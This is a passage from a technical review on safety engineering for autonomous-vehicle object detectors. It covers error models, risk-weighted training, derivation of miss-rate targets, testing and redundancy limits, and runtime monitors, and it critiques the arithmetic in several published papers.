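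An error model can also be simple enough for mathematical analysis. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models misses as random switching between "detected" and "not detected", adds measurement noise, and applies the model to a car that keeps its distance from the one ahead. The paper derives a condition under which the average squared error in the car's state stays below a fixed limit. To meet it, the controller must correct errors quickly enough to offset how often and how long the detector drops out. The condition holds for every sequence of misses the model can produce, whereas simulation can only sample them. But a limit on the average still allows an occasional large error, and one large error is enough for a collision. The analysis also assumes that the car's behaviour is close to linear.

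The less demanding methods are useful for deciding where to apply the more demanding ones. An engineer could discard poor detectors based on their offline scores, run the error model thousands of times to find dangerous scenarios, and then concentrate full sensor simulation and track tests on those scenarios. The last step is necessary because nobody can confirm an error model from its own output. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that properly checking a model fitted to real data requires physical tests in which the real car behaves much as the simulated one did.

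### Training a detector on the consequences of its errors

Ordinary training penalises a detector for differing from the marked boxes, wherever the difference occurs. If engineers can calculate what an error leads to, they can include that in the penalty. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, do this with a risk function:

ρ(s, e) = the expected future cost of making error e in situation s

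The calculation assumes a fixed controller and a rough statistical model of later errors. A more cautious version averages only the worst outcomes, which gives some protection if the error model is wrong.

The function changes training in two ways. One is to add it to the ordinary penalty, with a factor λ that sets how much it counts:

penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × ρ(s, e)

This biases the remaining errors in the safer direction, for example toward underestimating the gap to the car ahead rather than overestimating it.

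The other is to collect more training data from situations where an error would do the most harm:

weight of s = (highest ρ for any error in s) − (ρ for no error in s)

This weight is low when a collision is either easy to avoid or certain. At 50 km/h, a missed frame hardly matters if the pedestrian is 80 m away. If she is 10 m away, the car will hit her even with perfect detection. The weight is greatest just beyond 20 m, where the car can still stop, but only if the detector misses no frames.

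Corso and colleagues tested both changes on a camera system that detects other aircraft. They simulated 1,000 encounters in which two aircraft would pass within 50 m vertically and 100 m horizontally if neither took action. Compared with ordinary training, the new penalty alone reduced these near-collisions slightly, the new training data alone reduced them by 33%, and both changes together reduced them by 37%. The improved detector found the other aircraft sooner and more often while there was still time to avoid it.

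Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing better training images, which any developer could do without changing the detector. The figures come from simulated images and three training runs per method, and some of the assumptions suit aircraft better than cars. The method leaves false detections out of the risk because they do not cause collisions in the air, but a car that brakes for a false detection can be hit from behind. It also records only whether a near-collision happens, not how severe it is. Braking for a pedestrian who appears 10 m ahead would lower the impact speed from 50 to about 40 km/h, and a cost function for cars should reflect that reduction. Finally, the method assumes that the system does not filter its estimates over time, but nearly every self-driving car has a tracker that does.

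Esen and Liao applied a simpler version to a self-parking car at DENSO, a car-parts manufacturer. Their penalty is higher when the detector's box fails to cover the whole pedestrian, and it also depends on distance. The retrained detector made about as many accurate predictions as one with ordinary training, but fewer unsafe ones. An oversized box does little harm in a car park, where the car never exceeds 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) and can stop in about 1.4 m. On a busy street, oversized boxes would make the car brake for people who are safely on the pavement.

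*Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) trains a detector within the whole driving loop. The detector feeds a planner that drives a simulated car in CARLA, and four rules score the drive on collisions, distance from the vehicle ahead, needless braking and progress. The collision rule uses the square of the car's speed, so faster impacts score worse. When a wrong box leads to a broken rule, training pushes the detector towards the correct box, more strongly for worse violations. The planner can be any program because the method uses only its results.

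The researchers compared three versions, one trained for detection accuracy, one on the driving rules, and one on both. Lower scores are better.

| Trained on | Collision rule, clear weather | Collision rule, fog | All four rules, clear weather | All four rules, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | 42.8 | 303.6 | 105.6 | 479.3 |
| Driving rules | 25.1 | 47.4 | 76.5 | 129.4 |
| Both | 45.7 | 86.1 | 102.3 | 164.0 |

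Training on the rules alone gave the best totals in both kinds of weather, although all three versions had trained only in clear weather. The version trained this way was 84% accurate on vehicles ahead in the same lane, against 54% for the version trained on accuracy, but it was less accurate on everything else, at 58% against 66%. The method is designed to make this trade-off, since the simulated car responded only to what was in its lane. A car that also had to turn or change lanes would need to detect the objects on which this version became less accurate.

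The size of the improvement is uncertain because Fan and colleagues do not report how many scenarios they tested or how much the scores varied. Combining the two rewards also made the collision score slightly worse in clear weather. If the scores are totals with speeds in metres per second, a single collision at 63 km/h would account for the whole score of 303.6 in fog.

Training on consequences also ties the detector to the planner and simulator that produced them. If the company changes how the car brakes, the consequences of errors change and the detector may be biased in the wrong direction. A closed-loop test in the same simulator is also no longer independent, because the detector may have learned to exploit quirks of the simulation. Fan and colleagues tested on a different map from the training map, but with the same simulator, controller and rules. A developer who trains this way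 needs to keep at least one closed-loop test, preferably on a track, out of training.

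## Setting performance targets for the detector

Closed-loop tests show what a particular error leads to, but to set a target, a developer also needs to know how rare such errors must be. That depends on how much harm from the vehicle people will tolerate. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the literature and found little work that systematically derives a learned component's requirements from those of the whole system. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, refers to "performance targets" without defining them.

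### From harm per hour to misses per frame

The derivation starts from a product of three terms:

harm per hour = dangerous encounters per hour × chance of missing too many frames in an encounter × chance that this causes harm

Suppose a company will accept one serious collision per 10 million hours of driving from failing to detect pedestrians who step into the road. Its recordings show that someone steps out dangerously close once every 100 hours. If the company cautiously assumes that every such failure causes a serious collision, the car can fail to detect the pedestrian in at most one of every 100,000 of these encounters.

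The number of frames the detector can safely miss depends on the vehicle. In the 40 m example at 50 km/h, the tracker needs four detections in a row within 14 frames, so the detector can miss the first ten. Most derivations fail at the last step, which is to convert "one encounter in 100,000" into a miss rate per frame.

As in the simulated error models, the chance of a long run of misses depends on whether one miss makes the next more likely. A detector with 90% recall misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. If frames are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If each miss makes the next 90% likely, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%, even though recall is still 90%.

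Real misses tend to persist from frame to frame because their causes do. For example, a pedestrian's dark clothing will still make them hard to detect a tenth of a second later. In a nuScenes recording analysed in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, the perception software missed the vehicle ahead for 38 annotated frames, or about 19 s. If misses were independent, even a detector with a 50% miss rate would miss 38 frames in a row only about once in 275 billion tries.

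The table shows the miss rates that would keep failures to one encounter in 100,000, under different assumptions.

| How misses occur | What the tracker needs | Highest miss rate per frame | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | One detection in the first 11 frames | 35% | 65% |
| Independently | Four detections in a row within 14 frames | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Each miss makes the next 90% likely | Four detections in a row within 14 frames | 0.002% | 99.998% |

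The 65% figure is based only on an unbroken run of misses. It is far too lenient for this tracker, because misses in just the fourth, eighth and twelfth frames prevent confirmation. A recall of 98.7% is enough if misses are independent, but if they persist from frame to frame, a detector with that recall fails in about one encounter in 160, roughly 600 times the acceptable rate.

Average recall therefore cannot be the target. The company can instead measure the failure directly, as the share of encounters in which the tracker has not confirmed the pedestrian by the time the car must brake. This measure needs no assumption about how misses are related.

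The company also has to check the target separately for different distances and conditions. At 50 km/h, a pedestrian who appears 30 m away leaves the tracker seven frames, half as many as at 40 m. Darkness may matter even more. Suppose the car fails in one daytime encounter in a million and one night-time encounter in 10,000, and a tenth of encounters happen at night. The overall failure rate is then 1.1 in 100,000, just over the limit, and more than 90% of the failures happen at night. A test set recorded mostly by day would hide this. None of the earlier work reviewed in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* examines whether a detector that meets its target in one condition also meets it in another.

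### Approaching a stopped car

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works through the derivation of performance targets for a real detector. The derivation is part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. The car drives in a small city in clear summer weather at up to 40 km/h and runs the lidar detector PointPillars at ten frames a second. The hazard is a stopped car ahead.

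The tracker loses the stopped car after nine missed frames. The planner then treats the road as clear, and in the worst case the self-driving car accelerates. Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that 0.48 s without braking, or five more frames, can make a crash unavoidable. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames.

They tested the detector only on the car directly ahead and ignored every other error. PointPillars missed that car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary KITTI images and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones, which had more than ten objects within 40 m. To allow for chance in the sample, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval, which gave miss rates of 6.7% and 11.0%. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent and p is the miss rate, then

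chance of at least 14 misses = the sum, for k from 14 to 55, of C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose which k frames the detector misses. The result is about one in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and one in 490 for crowded ones. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, it comes to one in 10,000 approaches.

Salay and colleagues' final bound on the probability of a crash is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At ten frames a second, that amounts to 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 126 hours. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, since they assume a stopped car at every intersection and count any 14 misses as a crash, even scattered ones that the tracker would bridge.

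Crowded scenes account for 89% of the estimated risk, even though the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them, because testing on only 67 crowded images leaves a wide margin of uncertainty. If the detector had the same 4.5% miss rate on 1,479 crowded images, the total risk estimate would fall to about a ninth of its current value. The most useful next step would therefore be to collect more test images of crowded scenes before trying to improve the detector's performance in them.

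By contrast, assuming that misses are independent can understate the risk. With a miss rate of 6.7%, if each miss made the next 90% likely, the chance of missing the first 14 frames would be 1.7%, about 1,500 times the figure for ordinary scenes. Salay and colleagues say that independence is appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where one miss probably means that the detector will miss the car in every later frame too. They suggest separate formulas for the two groups. A company would then need to know how often its cars meet a vehicle that the detector cannot recognise, which it cannot learn from an average over ordinary cars.

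*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the scenario with the same nine and five misses. These figures apply to one tracker, one set of brakes and a top speed of 40 km/h, so a faster car would need its own figures.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies a similar formula in aviation, to software that detects airport signs while an aircraft taxis. The limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation, and the software confirms a sign after detecting it in a set number of images. If it had to detect the sign in at least five of ten images, the limit would allow a miss rate of about 10.5% per image. This formula also treats every image as independent.

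### The York lane-detection case

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, try to allow for errors that persist. Their case, from the University of York, is about lane markings rather than objects. A camera system keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 m/s (112 km/h), and the requirements start at the level of the vehicle and go down to the learned model.

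| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stays within the safe part of the road, with fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures an hour |
| Perception | The error in the car's sideways position exceeds 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ an hour |
| Perception, when markings disappear | Continues from earlier detections for at most 0.94 s |
| Learned model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |

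The paper treats 0.94 s as 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second, so 143 frames last 1.43 s.

Requirements written this way are useful because they state how long an error may last and because each applies to a defined part of the operational design domain, such as driving in sun or in rain. Shahbeigi and colleagues also recognise that probabilities cannot cover systematic failures, such as a kind of marking that the model never detects. Developers have to remove these failures, and if testing reveals one they can reproduce, they have to repeat the safety process.

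The arithmetic fails in the step from 143 frames to an error rate per frame. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the failure rate grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame, and they require the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They conclude that the initial rate must be below 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. On a plain reading, however, growth of 1.05 per frame multiplies the initial rate by about 1,070 over 143 frames, so the initial rate would have to be below 5.6 × 10⁻¹³.

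Multiplying all 143 rates together, as for an unbroken run of errors, does give the figure of 0.027. But rates that start at 0.027 pass 1 after about 75 frames, and a probability cannot exceed 1. If the rates are capped at 1, the same calculation allows an initial rate of about 0.24. The same growth factor therefore gives a limit of less than one in a trillion or almost one in four, depending on the interpretation.

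The units also differ: the limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to a stretch of 143 frames, while the limit for the whole vehicle applies to an hour. An hour contains about 2,500 such stretches, so the detector's limit would allow 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, 150 times the limit for the whole vehicle.

Shahbeigi and colleagues then choose a minimum accuracy of 0.889, which allows four times as many errors as 0.973. They cite test results and other safeguards in the design to justify this, but give no figures for either. A second limit allows the model to report no marking in 79.8% of frames. That number is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it depends on frames being independent, an assumption the growth factor was meant to avoid.

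The recall and precision targets come from the limits of 0.798 and 0.027. Yet on a road where markings are always visible, a model with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 makes an error in 9.4% of frames. That meets the looser accuracy target but is more than three times the 0.027 limit. The position target also uses the wrong unit. It limits the mean squared error to "0.66 m", but squared errors are in square metres, and 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 m.

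Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to a later paper, which may supply the missing steps. As published, the case is a useful model for writing a requirement, but its recall and precision figures are not suitable for reuse.

### Counting dangerous misses by the hour

Oboril and colleagues limit the number of severe misses per hour, those that could lead to a serious injury, instead of using recall. They multiply that number by the share of driving time in which a miss would cause a collision to get the rate of severe collisions. In 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorways, the share was 19.9%. (The paper also prints 17.6%, but its table gives 19.9%.) To have at most one severe collision in a million hours, the car may have only one severe miss in 200,000 hours. Human drivers on German motorways have one severe accident in about 130,000 hours.

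Oboril and colleagues then tested PointPillars on 1.4 hours of recordings and found three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a separate miss gives 12.1 misses an hour and a collision every 0.4 hours. Counting only three misses gives a collision every 2.3 hours. Neither count is quite right, because a tracker bridges short misses but not long ones. They acknowledge this and plan to add miss duration to the model.

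By either measure, the detector falls short of human drivers by a factor of more than 50,000. This result is weak evidence about commercial cars, because the test used one academic lidar detector and assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still while the self-driving car drove at the speed limit.

Multiplying the two rates also assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Rain can violate this assumption because it makes vehicles harder to detect and lengthens braking distances. Salay and colleagues note the same link between poor visibility and slippery roads.

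### Using human perception as the target

Mori's dissertation, *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving* (Technical University of Darmstadt, 2024), bases its requirements on what people can perceive rather than on a tolerable rate of harm. Drawing on published experiments, Mori requires the detector to report an object within 150 ms, with its distance correct to within 15% and its direction to within 5°.

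To check the tolerances, Mori added errors to object lists and gave the lists to a neural network that predicts how human drivers will move. Errors too small to matter to a human driver should have left the predictions about as accurate. The results supported the 15% limit but suggested that the 5° limit was too generous. He could not test the 150 ms limit because the nuScenes recordings have human annotations only every 500 ms.

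By these standards, three widely used detectors made errors that could contribute to a collision at a rate of 0.72 to 0.82 per object. The safety implications of these rates are hard to judge because the tolerances define which errors count as failures but not how many failures are acceptable. The tolerances also don't account for the car's speed or brakes. At ten frames a second, the 150 ms tolerance covers one or two frames, which is stricter than the car needs at 50 km/h in the 40 m example but too lenient at 70 km/h.

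Human performance is still a useful guide when nobody can calculate a limit from harm, such as how accurately a detector must report the direction of a distant cyclist. A developer could use Mori's tolerances as starting values and tighten them where the vehicle has less room.

### What testing can prove

Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a company needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

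T = ln 20 ÷ λ, or about 3 ÷ λ

For a limit of 10⁻⁸ an hour, as in the York case, this comes to about 300 million hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years. One failure in that time would raise the total to about 470 million hours. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a stricter limit of 10⁻⁹ an hour for accidents caused by sensing mistakes, and calls it unrealistic to drive the billion hours needed to check it.

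Less strict targets are more feasible to test than some of the literature suggests. At 30 mph, 10 million hours of test driving would cover 300 million miles, but *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) puts the distance at 30 billion miles and therefore calls it "clearly infeasible". Waymo had reported more than 200 million driverless miles by 2026. However, 95% confidence in a rate of one failure in 10 million hours would take 900 million miles. Waymo also drove its miles with many versions of its software, and the 2020 paper argues that every update restarts the count.

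Converting the hourly limit into a limit per encounter leaves the company with the same amount of test driving. To show that the car fails in fewer than one encounter in 100,000, the company needs 300,000 encounters without a failure. If an encounter occurs once every 100 hours, collecting them takes 30 million hours, the same as testing the original limit of one collision in 10 million hours. The company saves time only if it can produce encounters faster than ordinary traffic does, or build the system from parts that are easier to test.

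### Redundant sensors

Suppose a car has a camera system and a lidar system, each with its own detector, and each system fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁸. The company could then test each system for 30,000 failure-free hours instead of testing the whole car for 300 million. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* makes this argument for two independent sensing systems.

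The car also needs a rule for when the systems disagree. If it brakes whenever either one reports an obstacle, misses become rarer but the false detections of both add up. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proposes a majority vote, in which two subsystems have to agree, and this reduces both kinds of error.

The saving disappears if the two systems share even a few failures. If the lidar system also fails in 1% of the camera system's failures, both fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour, 100 times the limit. To stay within 10⁻⁸, the lidar system can fail in no more than one of every 10,000 camera failures. Showing this by observation would take 30,000 camera failures with the lidar system working every time. At one camera failure every 10,000 hours, that again means 300 million hours of driving.

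There is good reason to expect cameras and lidar to fail together, since fog, heavy rain and snow affect both, as the 2017 paper acknowledges. The paper argues that approximate independence is still likely because it treats misses and false detections separately. This separation helps if fog makes the camera miss objects and the lidar report false ones, but not if both miss the same pedestrian.

Using different software doesn't remove the problem either. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) found that neural networks for the same vision task made correlated errors, at least in some cases, even when they had separate training data and different designs. Training the networks specifically to be independent did not eliminate the correlation.

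Mori estimated the best that combining detectors could achieve by assuming that a combination is right whenever at least one of its detectors is right, which no real system can guarantee. This ideal combination made fewer errors than any single detector. But for kinds of error with a rate below 10%, it failed more often than it would have if the detectors' errors had been independent. Adding a third detector helped little, and pairing a camera with lidar had no clear advantage over pairing two lidar detectors. This is limited evidence against mixing sensors, because he tested only one camera detector, on one dataset. Some shared errors probably came from small or partly hidden objects, which are difficult for any sensor on the same car.

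A second sensor is worth having, but a company should not multiply the two sensors' failure rates to estimate how often both fail unless it has evidence about how often they fail together. It can gather some of that evidence faster by testing in fog, heavy rain and darkness, where each sensor fails more often.

### Choosing scenarios and counting earlier evidence

Scenario-based testing deliberately creates dangerous encounters, in simulation or on a track. A simulator can run 300,000 pedestrian encounters that would take 30 million hours to observe in traffic. But the accuracy of the result depends on how realistic the simulated sensor data is, and converting the result into harm per hour requires knowing how often each scenario occurs. Oboril and colleagues found that even with 150 hours of motorway recordings, each added file still changed the distribution of speeds considerably. The recordings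 are also of human drivers, and a self-driving car that follows at a different distance will encounter dangerous situations at a different rate.

The list of scenarios may be incomplete too. Salay and colleagues mention a US government list that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, and suggest using the remaining 0.6% to estimate the risk from unlisted scenarios. That remainder is large compared with the strictest targets. If severe accidents happen once in 130,000 hours, as for human drivers on German motorways, 0.6% of them is 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, more than four times the York limit for the whole vehicle. The list is also based on crashes by human drivers, so it may miss failures specific to automated systems, such as discarding a pedestrian's past movement after reclassifying her as a bicycle.

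Prior knowledge can replace some of the testing. In the simplest Bayesian calculation, it counts as failure-free hours the company has already driven. If earlier evidence is worth 100 million hours, a limit of 10⁻⁸ requires 200 million more. Deciding what the evidence is worth is difficult. Hours driven with an earlier version of the detector are relevant if the company has changed little, but a retrained network may miss objects that the old one found. If the company did only 30,000 hours of new testing, prior knowledge would have to supply 99.99% of the evidence, and the conclusion would rest almost entirely on engineers' judgement.

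If a company cannot show that its detector meets the target, it can also change how the car drives. In the 40 m example, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h gives the tracker 23 frames instead of 14. The extra frames would make failures extremely rare if misses were independent, but they prevent only about 60% of failures if each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another. In that case, the company also has to find out why the misses persist.

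## Monitoring the detector while the car drives

Testing measures a detector's miss rate in the conditions that engineers thought to test. On the road, the car also needs warning of a detector failure while there is still room to brake. A runtime monitor is a component that looks for signs of such a failure.

While the car drives, the monitor has no true list of objects to check the detector's list against, so a list that omits a pedestrian looks the same as a list for an empty road. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) explains that correct answers are often unavailable for learned systems in operation, so engineers watch for changes in the inputs or outputs instead. The monitor has to infer missed objects from such indirect signs, and no kind of sign reveals all of them.

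### What a monitor can look for

One sign that the detector may be wrong is an input unlike its training data. During development, engineers record the usual range of some properties of the training images. During driving, the monitor calculates these properties for each new image and raises an alarm if any is out of range. This catches glare, sensor noise or a dirty lens, but not a pedestrian the detector misses in an ordinary image. More elaborate monitors compare the network's internal representation of the image with those from training. These can also fail, according to the National Academies committee, because a network learns only the features its training task requires. The representation of a new kind of object can therefore resemble those from training if the object differs in a feature that never varied in training.

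A monitor can also check whether the car has left its operational design domain by comparing measured conditions, such as position, light and rain, with written limits. People can inspect these rules, but the rules don't detect misses inside the domain, and measuring fog may require an error-prone vision system. NHTSA is investigating a failure of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which relies on a human driver to take over. Its "degradation detection system" is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The agency opened its investigation in October 2024 after crashes in which the system allegedly failed to do so, and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the system detected the problem too late.

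The detector's own uncertainty is another sign that it may be wrong. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that 90% of the boxes it scores at 0.9 are real objects. Engineers can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. Uncertainty estimates help the planner handle a doubtful box, but when the detector misses an object completely, there may be no box to score. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) found that low confidence predicted missed objects worse than chance. They think the likely reason is that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so more chances for one high score.

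Consistency checks flag contradictions, such as a tracked pedestrian vanishing in the middle of the road or turning into a vehicle. In the Tempe crash, the label had changed twice by 4.2 s before impact, and the car needed about 2.3 s to stop within its normal limits. A monitor that reacted to the second change would have had almost 2 s to spare. Checks over time cannot catch an object that the detector never reports. Comparing sensors can reveal such an object if at least one of them detects it, for example when lidar points appear in the lane where the camera detector reports nothing.

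The last approach is to search for obstacles again by simpler means. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Perception Simplex*. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes the design, a conventional algorithm groups lidar points into obstacles, without any learning, and overrides the learned software if that has missed something in the way. Geometry guarantees detection when

height of obstacle ≥ k × distance + b

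where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 m. The check will then find anything at least 0.6 m high within 20 m, which is about the distance the car in the 40 m example needs to stop from 50 km/h. A person lying on the road, 0.3 m high, is certain to be found only within 5 m. The guarantee therefore limits the car's speed according to the smallest obstacle it must not hit.

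The check detects that an obstacle exists but does not identify it, and its only response is to bring the car to a complete stop. It would not recognise a school bus's stop arm or detect that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road.

### A monitor with readable rules

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tests a monitor that predicts misses from the conditions in which the camera took the picture. The paper uses the stopped-car scenario from Salay and colleagues' safety case. The monitor describes each image by its weather, type of street and time of day, whether it is blurred or low in contrast, and numerical scores for brightness, clearness and contrast. Training groups images with similar conditions and learns a rule for each group, in the form "if the conditions resemble this example, the detector is unreliable". The rules are "fuzzy" because an image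 can resemble an example to varying degrees.

The researchers trained the monitor on 6,127 images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset, using the errors of a ready-made camera detector. The monitor formed ten groups and marked two as unreliable, one of dark city streets on clear nights and one of certain city streets on overcast days. The researchers excluded both from the operational design domain and tested the monitor on the remaining images from another set of 2,626, about 87% of that set.

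In these images, the detector missed a vehicle directly ahead about 0.5% of the time, or roughly 11 times. The monitor caught none of these misses and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the images. The paper's abstract claims a better increase in safety than other monitors achieved, but its own table gives a safety gain of zero. A neural network trained on the same conditions caught 85% of the dangerous misses, but it also rejected 77% of the images needlessly. (The table's total for dangerous misses varies from one monitor to another, although the detector and the images should be the same, so these percentages are approximate.)

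The paper attributes the low gain to the domain, which already excluded the worst conditions. That may be part of the reason, but a more basic limit is that a monitor of this design gives the same result for two pictures of the same street in the same light, even if the detector finds the car in one and misses it in the other. The rules are more useful to the engineers who decide where the car may drive, because they can read the rules and write them into the limits of the domain.

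### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three types. The first checks the operational design domain, the second checks whether the input resembles the training data, and the third looks for signs of error inside the model or in its output. They tested one of each on a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft, using 2,212 synthetic images, 20% of which the detector got wrong.

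| Monitor | Images rejected | Detector errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's position and attitude outside the permitted approach | 21% | 23% |
| Brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges unlike the training images | 19% | 20% |
| Unusual values inside the detector | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 41% | 48% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch the same share of errors as the share of images it rejected. On these images, the first two monitors found errors about as well as random rejection would, and only the third clearly did better. Together the three caught about half the errors, but they also needlessly rejected 31% of all images, which Dario and colleagues consider too many for a safety-critical system.

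The second monitor rejected degraded images much more often than the originals. In the heaviest simulated fog, it caught 96% of the errors but rejected 95% of the images. It detected the fog, as designed, but not whether the fog had caused an error.

Monitoring is likely to be harder on a road than on a runway approach. Every test image contained exactly one runway, so a detector that reported none must have been wrong, but a street may be empty, so a detector that reports nothing there may be right. The permitted approach to a runway can also be described by a short list of distances and angles, and nobody has an equally short list for a city junction.

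### Miss and false-alarm rates on the road

Several recent monitors use the detector's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of its network. TRIM, by Yatbaz and colleagues, monitors the lidar detector CenterPoint on nuScenes. It calculates five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, for each channel in two early stages of the detector's network. A small network then takes these statistics from four annotated frames spanning 1.5 s and estimates the chance that the detector is missing something now.

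A frame counted as an error if the detector missed at least one road user up to 50 m ahead and within 5.5 m to either side. That happened in 15% of the 6,019 test frames. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

| Frames with a miss that raise an alarm | Frames without a miss that raise an alarm | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
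| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

Random alarms would be right 15% of the time, so the monitor gives some information but not much. Examining four frames instead of one cut false alarms at the 95% setting from 82% to 76%. The alarm doesn't show where the missed object is. An object also counted as missed if the detector placed it more than 3 m from its real position. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor alongside other evidence rather than as an alarm on its own.

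Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, report better figures for camera detectors. Their monitor failed to flag 20% to 21% of the frames in which the detector missed an object on KITTI, and 3% to 13% on BDD100K, depending on the detector. They give no false-alarm rate, but their other scores imply that 62% to 98% of alarms were correct. This probably reflects the test more than the monitor. They counted missed objects anywhere in the image, at any distance, so frames with errors were probably common, which makes an alarm more likely to be correct by chance.

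None of these tests measures how well the monitor catches missed detections that would cause a collision, although that is the most important thing to measure for a car.

### Why most alarms will be false

Hazardous misses are rare enough to make most alarms false. Suppose the monitor judges one window each second, and one window in 100,000 contains a hazardous miss, or about one every 28 hours. Suppose also that it catches 95% of hazardous misses and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other windows, both far better than TRIM's figures.

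Ten million windows contain 100 hazardous misses, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises about 100,000 false alarms. Only one alarm in about 1,050 is right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of windows with a hazardous miss, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate. When p is very small, f matters far more than c. Raising c from 95% to 100% would barely change the result. For half the alarms to be right, f would have to fall to about one in 100,000, the same as the rate of the misses themselves.

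George Pappas, who chaired the committee, says in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* that people in machine learning may be happy with 95% or 97% performance, whereas engineers of safety-critical systems want error rates near one in a billion.

The alarm is still informative. The chance of a hazardous miss is one in 100,000 overall, about one in 1,000 when the alarm sounds, and about one in two million when it doesn't. Whether a chance of one in 1,000 justifies a response depends on the harm or disruption the response would cause.

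### Slowing down before stopping

If the monitor checks the detector once a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means 36 false alarms an hour. If the car made an emergency stop for each one, few people would ride in it, and the needless stops could cause more collisions than the monitor prevented. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) requires corrections to be "minimally invasive" to rule out the trivial solution of always braking and stopping, though it notes that invasiveness is not straightforward to measure.

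Slowing slightly causes much less delay. If the car drops from 50 to 45 km/h for three seconds, it loses about 0.3 s. Thirty-six such alarms add about 11 s to an hour's journey, plus a little for braking and accelerating. If a pedestrian appears 40 m ahead while the car is at 45 km/h, it has 18 frames to spare instead of 14, a gain of four frames, which is the number the tracker needs to confirm her. Slowing down at signs of doubt also reduced collisions in a simulation by Ganiuly and colleagues.

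A car can also respond to uncertainty in ways that have little downside. The National Academies committee suggests turning up the headlights at night and giving a wide margin to anything new that looks capable of moving.

Harder braking should require more evidence. Suppose a second monitor, with the same error rates, checks the scene after the first raises an alarm. If their errors are independent and the second also raises an alarm, the chance that the detector has made a hazardous miss is about one in 12. That could justify firm braking in a street with people nearby, though perhaps not an emergency stop on a motorway. But if spray from a lorry sets off both monitors, the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

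Waiting for a second sign uses up time, as Uber's one-second delay did in Tempe. A car can recover some of that time by slowing down while it checks.

### Whether the monitor fails with the detector

The main objection to monitoring is that most monitors are learned too, often from the same data as the detector, and may fail on the same inputs. For example, if a pedestrian in unusual clothing produces almost no response in the detector's network, a monitor that uses the network's activations may not detect anything unusual.

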